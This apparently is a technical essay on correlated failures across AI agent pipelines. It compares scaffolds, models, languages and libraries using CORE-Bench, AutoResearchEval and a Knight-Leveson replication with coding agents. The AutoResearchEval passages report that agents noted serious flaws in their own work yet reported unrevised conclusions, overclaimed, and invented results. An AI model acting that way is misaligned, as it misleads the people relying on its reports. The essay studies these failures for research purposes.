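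The pair also has no rerun baseline, so the small overlap may have nothing to do with the scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues repeated some runs, five times each for five models, but only in Codex CLI. More accurate agents were also more consistent, so these reruns can't show how consistent a less accurate agent would be in another scaffold.

At medium reasoning effort in both scaffolds, GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent and two in Codex CLI, and both of the Codex CLI failures were among the 19. Here φ is 0.24, the highest value possible with such unequal failure rates, although random placement would put both failures among the 19 about 23% of the time. Moving from CORE-Agent to Codex CLI fixed 17 tasks and broke none, but CORE-Agent would not help a team check Codex CLI's results, because it also failed both tasks that Codex CLI failed.

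One of the two shared failures was the drug-sensitivity task from the first section, which is also the closest thing in the study to a rerun test of a scaffold change. Of the 19 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in CORE-Agent, it passed 18 in at least one Codex CLI configuration. The exception must be the drug-sensitivity task, since it was the only one that Codex CLI failed at high effort. GPT-5.4 thus appears to have failed it in all eight Codex CLI configurations, which differed in reasoning effort and in the number of helper agents. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 completed the task by writing a small substitute for a package that would not install. Changing the scaffold therefore probably helped more than further runs in Codex CLI would have, but the evidence is only one task and one run in OpenCode.

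### Failures that follow the model

If failures come mostly from the model, a new scaffold will reproduce them. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this claim most clearly in *Guardian Agent Bench*. They tested six models in three frameworks for building agents (LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara) on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and calendar management. Most of the team works for Vectara, which makes one of the frameworks.

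Naik and colleagues report that a model's overall score varied by at most two or three points between frameworks, though DeepSeek-V3.2's ranged from 63.0 to 66.7. The mix of failures was about as stable. Leaving out a required tool call accounted for 56.7% to 57.2% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures across the three frameworks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share was 35.5% to 38.8%, and it more often chose a wrong tool or repeated a call.

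The scaffolds had little room to differ in this experiment. Every framework received the same instructions and tools, and the tools returned prepared responses. A typical scenario took about two rounds of tool calls. The agents had no software to install and no long computation to wait for, so the experiment left out many of the problems that made scaffolds perform differently on CORE-Bench.

Scaffolds with similar average scores can also fail on different tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 70.8 in LlamaIndex and 69.7 in LangChain, but on email tasks it scored 86.0 in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain. LangChain made up the difference in other domains. The email gap is the largest between frameworks in any domain, so chance may have exaggerated it. Still, the two frameworks can't have failed on exactly the same scenarios when their domain scores differ this much.

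In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks closer to real research. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. An agent has to come up with an idea, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on every task, and an AI judge checked the reports, code, data and logs for 45 patterns of failure. The judge found 12,712 instances in the 800 runs. On a sample that experts had also labelled, it agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

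In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent recorded a serious flaw in its own work during the review stage and then reported its conclusion unrevised. Four other patterns, including overclaiming and conclusions that the method did not support, were among the ten most common in all eight combinations. Because the same patterns recurred in every combination, Fei and colleagues attributed the weakness to the models rather than to any particular scaffold.

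Their design cannot support that conclusion, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, each with a different model. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. The study does show differences between models within one scaffold. In Claude Code, the judge found invented results in three runs with Opus 4.8 and in 36 with Qwen3.7-Max.

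A pattern that recurs across pipelines also does not show that their failures are correlated. If two pipelines each ignored a known flaw on 82.5% of tasks, both would ignore it on about 68% of tasks if they were independent, and on at least 65% in any case. An agent can also show such a pattern without getting a wrong result, for example by overclaiming in a report that contains the right number.

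The drug-sensitivity task from CORE-Bench gives more direct evidence that a model can behave the same way in different scaffolds. Opus 4.6 computed the correct value, 0.4929241, in three scaffolds, but each time it submitted 0.493, the rounded value from the figure's legend. Nadgir and colleagues had changed the grading to accept both values. A grader that required the unrounded number would have recorded three failures with the same wrong answer, so comparing answers across the scaffolds would not have revealed the error.

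### Failures that follow the scaffold

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that different scaffolds had distinct failure profiles. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 terminal-based programming tasks. Failures in Goose were mostly reasoning errors. Agents in OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at verification or reach the turn limit, and those in OpenCode tended to idle or run out of time. The same profiles appeared with both models.

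This agrees with the CORE-Bench results for OpenCode, where running out of time was also the largest category of failure. The models and tasks were different, which makes it more likely that the scaffold is responsible. The number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per solved task varied between scaffolds by up to a factor of 40. Success rates for a given model differed by at most eight points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance.

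Zhao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing seven models from 2025 in each of three scaffolds on 89 terminal tasks. MiniSWE is a lightweight scaffold, OpenHands is a platform with many tools, and Terminus2 works through an ordinary terminal session. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of the tasks in MiniSWE, 30% in OpenHands and 40% in Terminus2, while Qwen3 Coder's results ranged only from 29% to 31%. OpenHands was the best scaffold for GPT-5 and the worst for Devstral 2.

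These success rates imply that Gemini's result differed between MiniSWE and Terminus2 on at least 21% of tasks. For Qwen, the minimum is only about 2%, but the study's grid of runs covers the same tasks, so the tasks that changed outcome could be counted directly.

Zhao and colleagues also identified the error that caused the failure in each of 1,184 failed runs. They called 58% of these errors epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misread it. In one example, the system reported that the command "sudo" was not installed, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. Epistemic errors were the largest category in all 21 combinations, but their share of a model's failures could change considerably with the scaffold. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 57% in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus2. Naik and colleagues found a much smaller shift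 with their simpler tasks.

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built new tasks around each failure to distinguish an agent's habits from the difficulties of one task. For example, if an agent computes a total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the required report, the system might generate a database task that also ends with saving a file. They count the mistake as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of three or more such tasks. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of 15 models and seven scaffolds, and grouped them by cause into 536 descriptions.

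Some groups span several models. GPT-5.4-nano, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 all planned a required action but did not carry it out, and Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max kept researching and never created the file they were supposed to deliver. These groups do not show how often models fail on the same task, because Huang and colleagues generated tasks separately for each agent, starting from ones it had already failed. A team could still use the method to test a scaffold change by giving the generated tasks to the same model in another scaffold and checking whether the mistake recurs.

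### Mechanical failures and failures of judgement

One way to reconcile these findings is that changing the scaffold may mostly make mechanical failures more independent, while agents using the same model still tend to share failures of judgement. A mechanical failure occurs when an agent can't carry out or deliver the work, for instance because it runs out of time, can't install a package or makes an invalid tool call. A failure of judgement occurs when the agent could have done the work but relied on a false assumption, chose the wrong quantity or accepted weak evidence.

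A mechanical failure, such as a timeout, usually produces no answer, so nobody will mistake it for confirmation of another run's result. But a failure of judgement produces a plausible number, and a second pipeline may produce the same one. If changing the scaffold made only mechanical failures independent, a second scaffold would help a team get more answers but would do little to expose wrong ones.

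The CORE-Bench results only partly fit this idea. All 20 of OpenCode's failures were mechanical, whereas 21 of CORE-Agent's 26 were errors of judgement (a wrong quantity, a poor fallback or a rounding error). Opus 4.5 accounted for only seven of the 26 and Opus 4.6 for none, so GPT-5.4 must have made at least 14 of the errors of judgement. In Codex CLI, at the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 failed only two tasks in total, so changing the scaffold removed at least 12 errors of judgement without changing the model.

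A likely explanation is that mechanical faults lead to bad judgement. When GPT-5.4 could not find the data or run the code in CORE-Agent, it often took a number from a figure or the web. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to such fallbacks. In a scaffold where the code ran, the same model did not have to decide whether to use a fallback. A cause table records the bad choice at the end of the run but not the mechanical fault that led to it.

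The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a broader test. Multiplying each combination's failure rate by its share of epistemic errors gives the percentage of all runs that failed because of epistemic errors. Within a model, this percentage varied by 4 to 12 points across the three scaffolds, while the percentage that failed for other reasons varied by 8 to 16 points. The other failures therefore varied slightly more, as the idea predicts. With only 89 tasks, however, chance could account for much of the variation in both.

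The other failures in that study were also mostly not mechanical. The largest group came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and obstacles in the environment caused only about 9% of all decisive errors. However, Zhao and colleagues had excluded nearly 1,200 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure or testing software. Excluding them was sensible for a study of agents' behaviour, but it removed many of the failures that a different scaffold might have prevented.

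A before-and-after comparison by Naik and colleagues shows that changing the scaffold can have only a limited effect. They added guardrails to LlamaIndex that checked each tool call before it ran, to catch missing arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls, and sent the agent feedback so it could try again. Without the guardrails, Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. With them, it still failed 121 of those 151, plus two that it had previously passed.

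The guardrails reduced failures by almost a fifth. But the new pipeline would be a poor check on the original, because the two failed together on 121 scenarios, compared with 32 expected if their failures were independent (φ is about 0.86). The guardrails also ran on a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even this modest difference in which scenarios failed did not come from changing the scaffold alone.

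The AutoResearchEval results suggest a different kind of scaffold change, which is to block the final report until the agent fixes any serious flaw it has found or withdraws the claim. Agents often found such flaws and then ignored them, since nothing required them to act on their own review. Fei and colleagues think this change might help with flaws agents have already written down, but they did not test it. They see no similar remedy when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, because the run contains nothing for the scaffold to compare with the first.

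## Writing the same program with different coding agents and languages

The scaffold comparisons so far rest on a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, which is too few to measure overlapping failures precisely. Having agents write several programs from one specification allows a finer test, because a team can run all the programs on a million inputs and count how often they fail on the same input. Ron and colleagues did this when they repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents. The agents differed in scaffold, model and programming language, but all worked from the 1986 specification.

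### The Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues paired five scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenCode) with models in 23 combinations, each of which wrote the missile-launch program once in Pascal, Python and Rust. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 of the 69 attempts did. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. Cursor passed on all six of its attempts, while Gemini CLI passed on only eight of 15. Python had the highest pass rate (18 of 23) and Pascal the lowest (13 of 23). According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about the replication, agents that failed had no chance to correct their code.

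On the million test inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed 387 times, compared with about 700 for the student programs. The Shape of Code attributes the high 1986 failure rate to the use of students, since later experiments with human programmers also found far fewer errors.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). The observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, whereas in 1986 the ratio was ten. But this ratio is a poor guide to independence, because a single program that failed 10,469 times contributes about 85 of the expected 115. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 31, while the observed number would still be 429.

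The breakdown below, which shows which programs' failures overlapped, is reconstructed from the published totals. It exactly reproduces the reported numbers of coincident failures and of pairs with identical failures.

| Programs | Language | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | All three | None |
| 16 | 8 Rust, 4 Python, 4 Pascal | The same 419 |
| 1 | Pascal | About 970, including the 419 |
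| 1 | Python | 10,469, including the 419 |
| 1 | Python | About 435, none of them shared |
| 2 | 1 Python, 1 Pascal | The same 10 |

In the replication, 18 of the 48 programs failed together on 419 inputs, whereas in 1986 no input made more than eight programs fail.

### Pairs within and across agents

φ is undefined for most pairs of programs because at least one of the two never failed, so the table also gives the number of identical failures as a share of all pairs. The figures for pairs in the same language follow from the other totals.

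| Pair | All pairs | φ defined | Identical failures | Share where φ is defined | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold | 221 | 52 | 34 | 65% | 15% |
| Different scaffolds | 907 | 158 | 87 | 55% | 10% |
| Same language | 367 | 64 | 40 | 63% | 11% |
| Different languages | 761 | 146 | 81 | 55% | 11% |

Programs from different scaffolds were somewhat less likely to have identical failures. This may be an effect of the models rather than the scaffolds, because each scaffold ran different models. The 210 pairs with a defined φ also come from only 21 programs, so changing two or three programs could shift the percentages considerably.

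None of Codex's 11 programs failed. If the 18 programs with the 419 shared failures were a random selection from the 48, the chance that none of them would be Codex's is about 1 in 400. Programs by the same model probably resemble one another, so the true chance is higher, but Codex or OpenAI's models may well have some advantage on this problem. Running an OpenAI model in Claude Code or OpenCode would help to show whether the agent or the model is responsible.

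For language, the small difference disappears once the pairs with flawless programs are included. The Shape of Code also reports no significant difference between the languages, though its counts differ slightly from the paper's. It adds that detecting one would take a much larger sample.

### The enclosing-circle fault

The 419 shared failures come from two of the fifteen launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is met if the data contain three points, a given number of places apart in the list, that do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires that some three points do fit inside another circle. Checking whether three points fit requires the radius of the smallest circle that encloses them, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three.

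The smallest circle enclosing three points is the circle through all three, unless the points form an obtuse triangle. The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) form an obtuse triangle. Their smallest enclosing circle has the long side as its diameter, so its centre is (4, 0) and its radius is 4. The third point is inside this circle, 2 from the centre. The circle through all three points has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. If the specified radius is 4.5, the points fit, but the faulty program compares 5 with 4.5 and reports that they don't. The two methods agree when the specified radius is below 4 or at least 5.

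The circles differ more in size as the triangle flattens. If the third point is (4, 1), the circle through all three points has a radius of 8.5, while the smallest enclosing circle still has a radius of 4.

Even then, the fault often has no effect on the output. Condition 9 needs only one set of three points that does not fit, so the faulty program still gives the right answer if the data contain a genuine case. This helps explain why such a basic mistake caused only 419 failures in a million tests. A program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

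Changing the language does not remove the fault, because the agent chooses the wrong geometry before it writes any code. The formula for a circle through three points works in Pascal, Python and Rust, and no compiler can detect that it solves a different problem. A scaffold that only runs the code and has the agent repair errors would also miss the fault, because the code runs without errors and its answers look plausible. In Ron and colleagues' example, a Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checks that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter. The triangle above passes that check, since 8 is less than 9, and the program then computes the wrong circle. A scaffold could catch this by making the agent test its routine on obtuse triangles against a second method.

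Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too critical of the circle conditions, which are clear but easy to get wrong. In the text printed by Knight and Leveson, the test is whether the points fit within or on a circle, and nothing suggests that all three must lie on the edge.

The launch problem may also be atypical because its logic contains many OR operations, which give "true" if any input is true (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*). A wrong intermediate value therefore stays hidden unless all the other inputs are false. This happens on the same test cases for every program, so unrelated faults can surface together. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, and calls the problem something of a "worst case". Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) likewise found correlated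 failures from apparently different logical errors. But the effect matters less for the replication, because 18 of its programs failed on the same 419 inputs through the same mistake.

### An ambiguous angle

Conditions 3 and 10 exposed a defect in the specification. Both test whether three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a number supplied with the data. The specification's glossary allows a program to measure an angle clockwise or anticlockwise. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can when programs compare numbers to only six significant digits, as the specification requires.

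Suppose ε is 3 and the angle, measured one way, is 0.141591. This is less than the lower threshold, π − 3, which is 0.141593, so the condition holds. Measured the other way, the same angle is 6.141594 and the upper threshold is 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so the program treats them as equal and the condition does not hold.

The reference program uses one of these methods, so the other counts as a failure, although both follow the instructions. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. They are probably the Python and Pascal programs with the same ten failures. If so, switching languages did not remove this fault either.

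If two pipelines disagree because one uses the wrong circle, we can use geometry to tell which is right. If they disagree because they measure the angle in different directions, the question is flawed, and someone has to revise it before either answer counts as correct. Comparing the pipelines won't reveal this flaw if both happen to choose the same direction. Knight and Leveson's specification still contained the flaw after their revisions, though they may have been right not to blame the specification for the common faults in their experiment.

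### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also tested whether a majority vote would help despite the shared failures, using all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

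Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for 56% of all the failures in the experiment. The other two members of its group outvote it on everything except the 419 shared inputs. A program with its failure rate would fail the entry test about 88% of the time. If this one had failed, the average would be 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group, and voting would reduce failures by 29% instead of 66%.

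The 419 shared failures remain after voting whenever at least two of the three programs contain the circle fault. With 18 faulty programs and 30 others, 4,590 groups contain two faulty programs (153 pairs, each combined with any of the 30 others) and 816 contain three. These 5,406 groups are 31.3% of all groups, so the circle fault causes an average of 131 failures per group (31.3% of 419), which is almost all the failures that remain after voting. The two programs that share ten failures add the last 0.03 to the average and cause failures in another 46 groups. That leaves 11,844 groups without failures, the number that Ron and colleagues report.

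Requiring one program in each language would not have helped. In the breakdown above, the fault affects eight of the 17 Rust programs, five of the 13 Pascal programs and five of the 18 Python programs. At least two of the three programs would be faulty in 31.8% of groups with one program per language, slightly more than among all groups of three. Larger groups would reduce failures only slowly, and groups of five would still average about 111.

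Bishop describes a similar limit in a NASA experiment with 20 human-written programs for an inertial measurement system. On average, groups of three failed about a quarter as often as single programs. The improvement was not larger mainly because many programs had near-identical faults.

### Changing the language across many problems

The replication used only one problem. Nogueira and colleagues published a broader study in July 2026 that used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models, working without a scaffold, wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. For each problem, every model produced five programs for each combination of language and prompting style. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

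Among the remaining programs with at least one failure, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. The proportion was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the value of variation by simulating majority votes. They calculated how far voting improved on single programs, then divided this by the improvement they would expect if failures were independent. A score of 100% means that voting worked as well as it would with independent failures, and 0% means that it did not help. These are the scores for groups of three:

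| What the groups share or vary | Same throughout | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 41% | 44% |

Mixing languages had a clear but modest benefit, less than half that of mixing models. The language row is misleading for a team that must keep its model, because groups that share a language can still contain different models. The 27% for single-model groups is more relevant. Each model wrote 75 programs per problem, 15 in each language, so only about one in 30 random groups of three would be entirely in one language, and nearly all the groups behind the 27% must have mixed languages. Even so, voting achieved only about a quarter of the gain that independence would have allowed, and some of that quarter may come from asking the model again rather than from mixing languages.

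Two Python programs tended to fail on the same inputs more than a Python and a Java program did (average z-scores of 2.34 and 1.88). Compiled languages such as C and C++ overlapped more than Python and Java, at 2.09. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Python programs fail alike because they rely more on high-level libraries, which leave fewer ways to make mistakes. If so, part of the apparent effect of language comes from libraries.

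The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, many programs crashed because they reserved too much memory on the stack, the small area that holds a function's local variables. A language that stores large arrays elsewhere might avoid that crash. Other shared mistakes were unrelated to language. One problem required finding which values on a grid were connected, and several programs used only totals such as the grid's dimensions, ignoring where the values were. The 34 faulty programs for that problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most were based on the same misconception, so the low overlap in failures concealed a common cause.

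The best single model, GPT-OSS, solved 98% of the problems for which it passed the basic tests, while voting with the best mixed pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. The study did not include the largest models of its time, whose remaining errors might overlap more or less than those of the models tested.

Bishop reviewed several experiments with human programmers and likewise concluded that the choice of language had little effect on how often programs had faults in common, although strongly typed, highly structured languages such as Ada tended to produce the fewest faults and low-level assembler the most. Brilliant and colleagues also expected minor differences in the development environment to do little to reduce correlated failures. A second language is therefore a weak substitute for a second model, although it may still expose a defect in a particular compiler or runtime.

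### When the specification is unsettled

Both 2026 studies gave every agent or model a fixed specification and accepted only one answer. A research question is usually less specific and may not state which data to exclude, how to treat missing values or which of several scores to report. Nogueira and colleagues therefore regard contest problems as a best case for independence. They think programs that fail together when the task is clear are unlikely to fail more independently when it is vague.

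That conclusion is plausible but does not necessarily follow, because an ambiguity makes two pipelines fail together only if both resolve it in the same wrong way. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Bishop reports that all the faults found by comparing the programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements, and that five appeared in only one program and two appeared in two. Different readings of the unclear requirements had made the programs disagree, and a comparison can detect such disagreements. Two pipelines that use the same model are more likely to start from the same reading, but neither 2026 study measured how much more likely.

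Debugging tends to increase the share of faults that come from the specification. In another reactor experiment, KFK, Bishop counts 12 specification faults among 104 in total. After acceptance testing, 10 of the remaining 18 faults came from the specification. An agent that repairs its code until it runs could have the same effect on a research task, because it would fix crashes and missing packages but not a misunderstanding of the question.

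One possible remedy is to give each pipeline a separately written brief, so that the specification varies too. Kelly and Avizienis ran an experiment with three specification languages, but Knight and Leveson considered the independence merely syntactic because the same person wrote all three specifications. The same objection would apply to two briefs written by one language model. Bishop notes that specifications written by independent authors may not be equivalent. Two pipelines could then both work correctly and still disagree because they had answered different questions. Ramamoorthy and colleagues addressed this by writing two specifications in a formal language and checking mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote a program, but few research questions can be specified that way.

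A more practical remedy is to settle ambiguities before comparing results. In later N-version experiments, a coordinator answered the teams' questions and sent every correction to all the teams. Bishop reports that a flight-control experiment at the University of Iowa and Rockwell used a refined version of this procedure and had no specification faults left after acceptance testing.

Research pipelines could do something similar. Each would list its assumptions before starting, and a person would settle the points where the lists differ. Assumptions that both pipelines make but don't list would still be missed.

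A team can estimate how often that happens by planting ambiguities. Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, built a tool that simulates specification errors in an N-version system to predict how likely common-mode failures are. A team testing research pipelines could similarly remove a necessary detail from a brief, such as which patients to exclude, and count how many pipelines fill the gap in the same way. Repeating this with the same model in different scaffolds would show whether the scaffold affects how a pipeline interprets the question.

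## Changing code libraries, and the dependencies that remain shared

Nogueira and colleagues suspected that Python programs fail alike partly because they rely on the same high-level libraries. A library is ready-made code that programs can call, for example to fit a regression or draw a chart. If they are right, a team could gain some independence by using different libraries in its second pipeline, while keeping the same model and language. The gain depends on what the new libraries do differently and on how much other software the two pipelines still share.

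### What a change of library changes

Two libraries can do the same job with different algorithms, default settings, numerical precision and bugs. Defaults are especially easy to overlook. NumPy and pandas, two standard Python libraries for working with numbers, calculate standard deviation differently by default. NumPy divides the sum of squared deviations by n, the number of values, while pandas divides it by n − 1. For the values 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, NumPy gives 2 and pandas gives 2.14. If one value is missing, NumPy's ordinary mean function returns "not a number", while pandas averages the remaining values.

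A library's default settings can also change a fitted model. Both scikit-learn and statsmodels offer logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. By default, scikit-learn adds a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, which often improves predictions. The standard version in statsmodels has no penalty. An agent that reports a coefficient as the effect of a drug will usually report a smaller effect with scikit-learn, and comparing its result with that of a pipeline using statsmodels would reveal the discrepancy.

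Numerical precision matters less often. PyTorch, a library for neural networks, stores numbers to about seven significant digits by default, and NumPy to about sixteen. At the lower precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the total unchanged, so a running count stops increasing there.

Changing libraries does not correct a wrong statistical assumption. Suppose a nurse in a trial measures 25 treated and 25 untreated patients twice each, and an agent mistakes the 100 measurements for 100 separate patients. If each patient's two measurements are nearly identical, the second adds almost no information, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. A p-value that should be 0.14 comes out at about 0.035. SciPy, statsmodels and R would all give this wrong value because the mistake, like the enclosing-circle fault, occurs before the agent calls any library.

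### Software beneath both pipelines

A direct dependency is a package that a project's developers choose and list themselves, and a transitive dependency is one that is included because another package needs it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that choosing a package also brings all of its transitive dependencies into the system.

The simplified tree below shows the dependencies of two pipelines. They use different frameworks for building programs around language models (CrewAI and DSPy) and different libraries for fitting a regression. An asterisk marks each package that appears in both.

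```
Pipeline A
├── CrewAI (runs the agent)
│   └── LiteLLM *
└── statsmodels (fits the regression)
    ├── pandas
    ├── patsy
    └── SciPy *
        └── NumPy *
            └── OpenBLAS *

Pipeline B
├── DSPy (runs the agent)
│   └── LiteLLM *
└── scikit-learn (fits the regression)
    ├── joblib
    ├── threadpoolctl
    └── SciPy *
        └── NumPy *
            └── OpenBLAS *
```

The pipelines share four of their eight packages. LiteLLM connects the framework to the language model, SciPy supplies statistical and scientific functions, NumPy stores and handles arrays of numbers, and OpenBLAS does linear algebra, such as multiplying matrices. Most of the software that does the arithmetic is therefore still the same, even though the team has changed the two packages it sees.

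Pipelines that share a package may use different parts of it, so a fault in the package does not always affect them all. For ordinary linear regression, statsmodels and scikit-learn call different linear-algebra routines by default, so a fault in one routine might affect only one pipeline. But both routines use the same basic matrix operations, and a fault there could affect both results.

Moving the second pipeline to R would replace SciPy and NumPy but not necessarily OpenBLAS, which many R installations also use. The overlap is easy to miss because the usual NumPy package for Linux contains its own copy of OpenBLAS, which does not appear in a list of installed Python packages.

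### What agents choose when left alone

If a team asks for a second analysis, the agent will probably pick the same libraries again. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave 525 Python tasks to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They excluded tasks that named a library used in the reference solution, and collected three programs per task. The prompt told the models to use an external library, but softer wordings gave similar results.

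All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. Each used only 32 to 39 libraries in total, which Twist and colleagues regard as a lack of diversity. That seems a weak argument, because the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34. Stronger evidence is that NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Pandas appeared in 58% of tasks, and Polars, a newer library with similar functions, in none.

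In a second test, each model wrote the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. Every response for a web scraper used the libraries Beautiful Soup and Requests. For deep learning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch all 100 times and Llama 3.2 used TensorFlow all 100 times, so the library differed between these two models but not between runs of either one.

The models were just as uniform in their choice of language, using Python for 90% to 97% of their solutions to general programming tasks. Twist and colleagues also set five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform with very short delays. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When the researchers asked the models which language would be best, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only seven of the 40.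 A model's recommendation is therefore a poor guide to what it will use, so a team that wants a particular library or language has to ask for it by name and then check the code.

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, found a similar overlap among six other models. They asked each model 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The models used 87 different libraries, 47 of them from outside Python's standard library. The models' separate counts of outside libraries add up to 181, so each outside library appeared, on average, in the code of almost four of the six models. Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because Latendresse and colleagues kept questions that mention a library. Half of the outside libraries were about eight years old or older.

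Both studies tested older models that answered a prompt without working in an existing project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) covers real work by five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries across 26,760 proposed code changes, a range that Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow preferences in the earlier study.

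Much of this variety probably came from the projects rather than the agents. The changes covered 1,832 code repositories. Although 22% of the changes imported an external library, only 1.3% added a new dependency, so the agents mostly used libraries the projects already had. Two pipelines that start from the same paper's published code are likely to inherit its libraries, along with any faults in them.

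More recent figures come from *What Fable Actually Chooses* by Amplifying, a firm that sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools. Amplifying ran Claude Code with two 2026 models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on requests such as "add caching". The two models had the same most frequent choice of tool on 80% of the 248 prompts they shared.

An earlier edition of the study gives a rough baseline for how often reruns agree. When Amplifying repeated a prompt three times with the same model and project, all three runs chose the same tool in 73% of cases and two of the three did in another 25%, so two runs picked at random would agree about 81% of the time. This is almost the same as the agreement between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The comparison is loose, because a model's most frequent choice is more stable than a single run, so changing the model probably has a somewhat larger effect than these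 figures suggest.

Changing the scaffold and the model together changed some tool choices but not others. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, compared Codex running GPT-5.3 with Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and found the same top choice in seven of 12 categories. The agreement was closer for basic Python tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy*, report that the two agents' rates of choosing uv, a program that installs packages, differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

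These categories come mostly from web development, and none of the studies covers the choice between, say, two packages for survival analysis. A team could measure such choices itself. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study that has yet to report results, proposes recording, for each decision, what share of runs choose the most popular library and whether that library is the same across agents and languages.

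Agents may also write their own code instead of using a library. Custom code made up 21% of Fable 5's choices in Amplifying's study, compared with 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5. In six of the seven categories where Ong found agreement, both agents' top choice was custom code. Custom code avoids library faults but exposes both pipelines to the model's mistakes, such as the enclosing-circle fault.

### One default behind nine failures

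The way a model uses a library can also cause many failures at once. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) built EvalAgent, a pipeline that writes code to evaluate other AI agents. They tested it on 20 agents, with two sets of instructions for each. To pass, the code had to run the first time and produce meaningful results. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, EvalAgent failed 14 of the 40 tasks.

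Nine of those 14 failures had the same cause. The code used DeepEval, a library for scoring the output of language models. DeepEval runs its scoring functions asynchronously by default, so it can start one before another has finished. This requires a programmer who defines a new measure to write an asynchronous version of its scoring function, but Sonnet wrote only the ordinary version. The nine programs were otherwise sound and worked when asynchronous mode was off. Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing this one problem would raise the success rate from 65% to 87.5%.

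DeepEval was working as designed, and the failures came from its default setting combined with Sonnet's habit. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, EvalAgent failed 15 tasks, none for this reason, because Haiku wrote simpler code that less often defined new measures. Haiku's failures came mainly from misusing Python's own functions and doing arithmetic on times stored as text. The two models could still fail the same tasks for different reasons, and even if their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on about five of the 40.

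The default applied to every task but stopped only nine of Sonnet's runs. Sonnet failed for 11 agents, but for eight of them it failed with only one of the two sets of instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore think retrying might often succeed.

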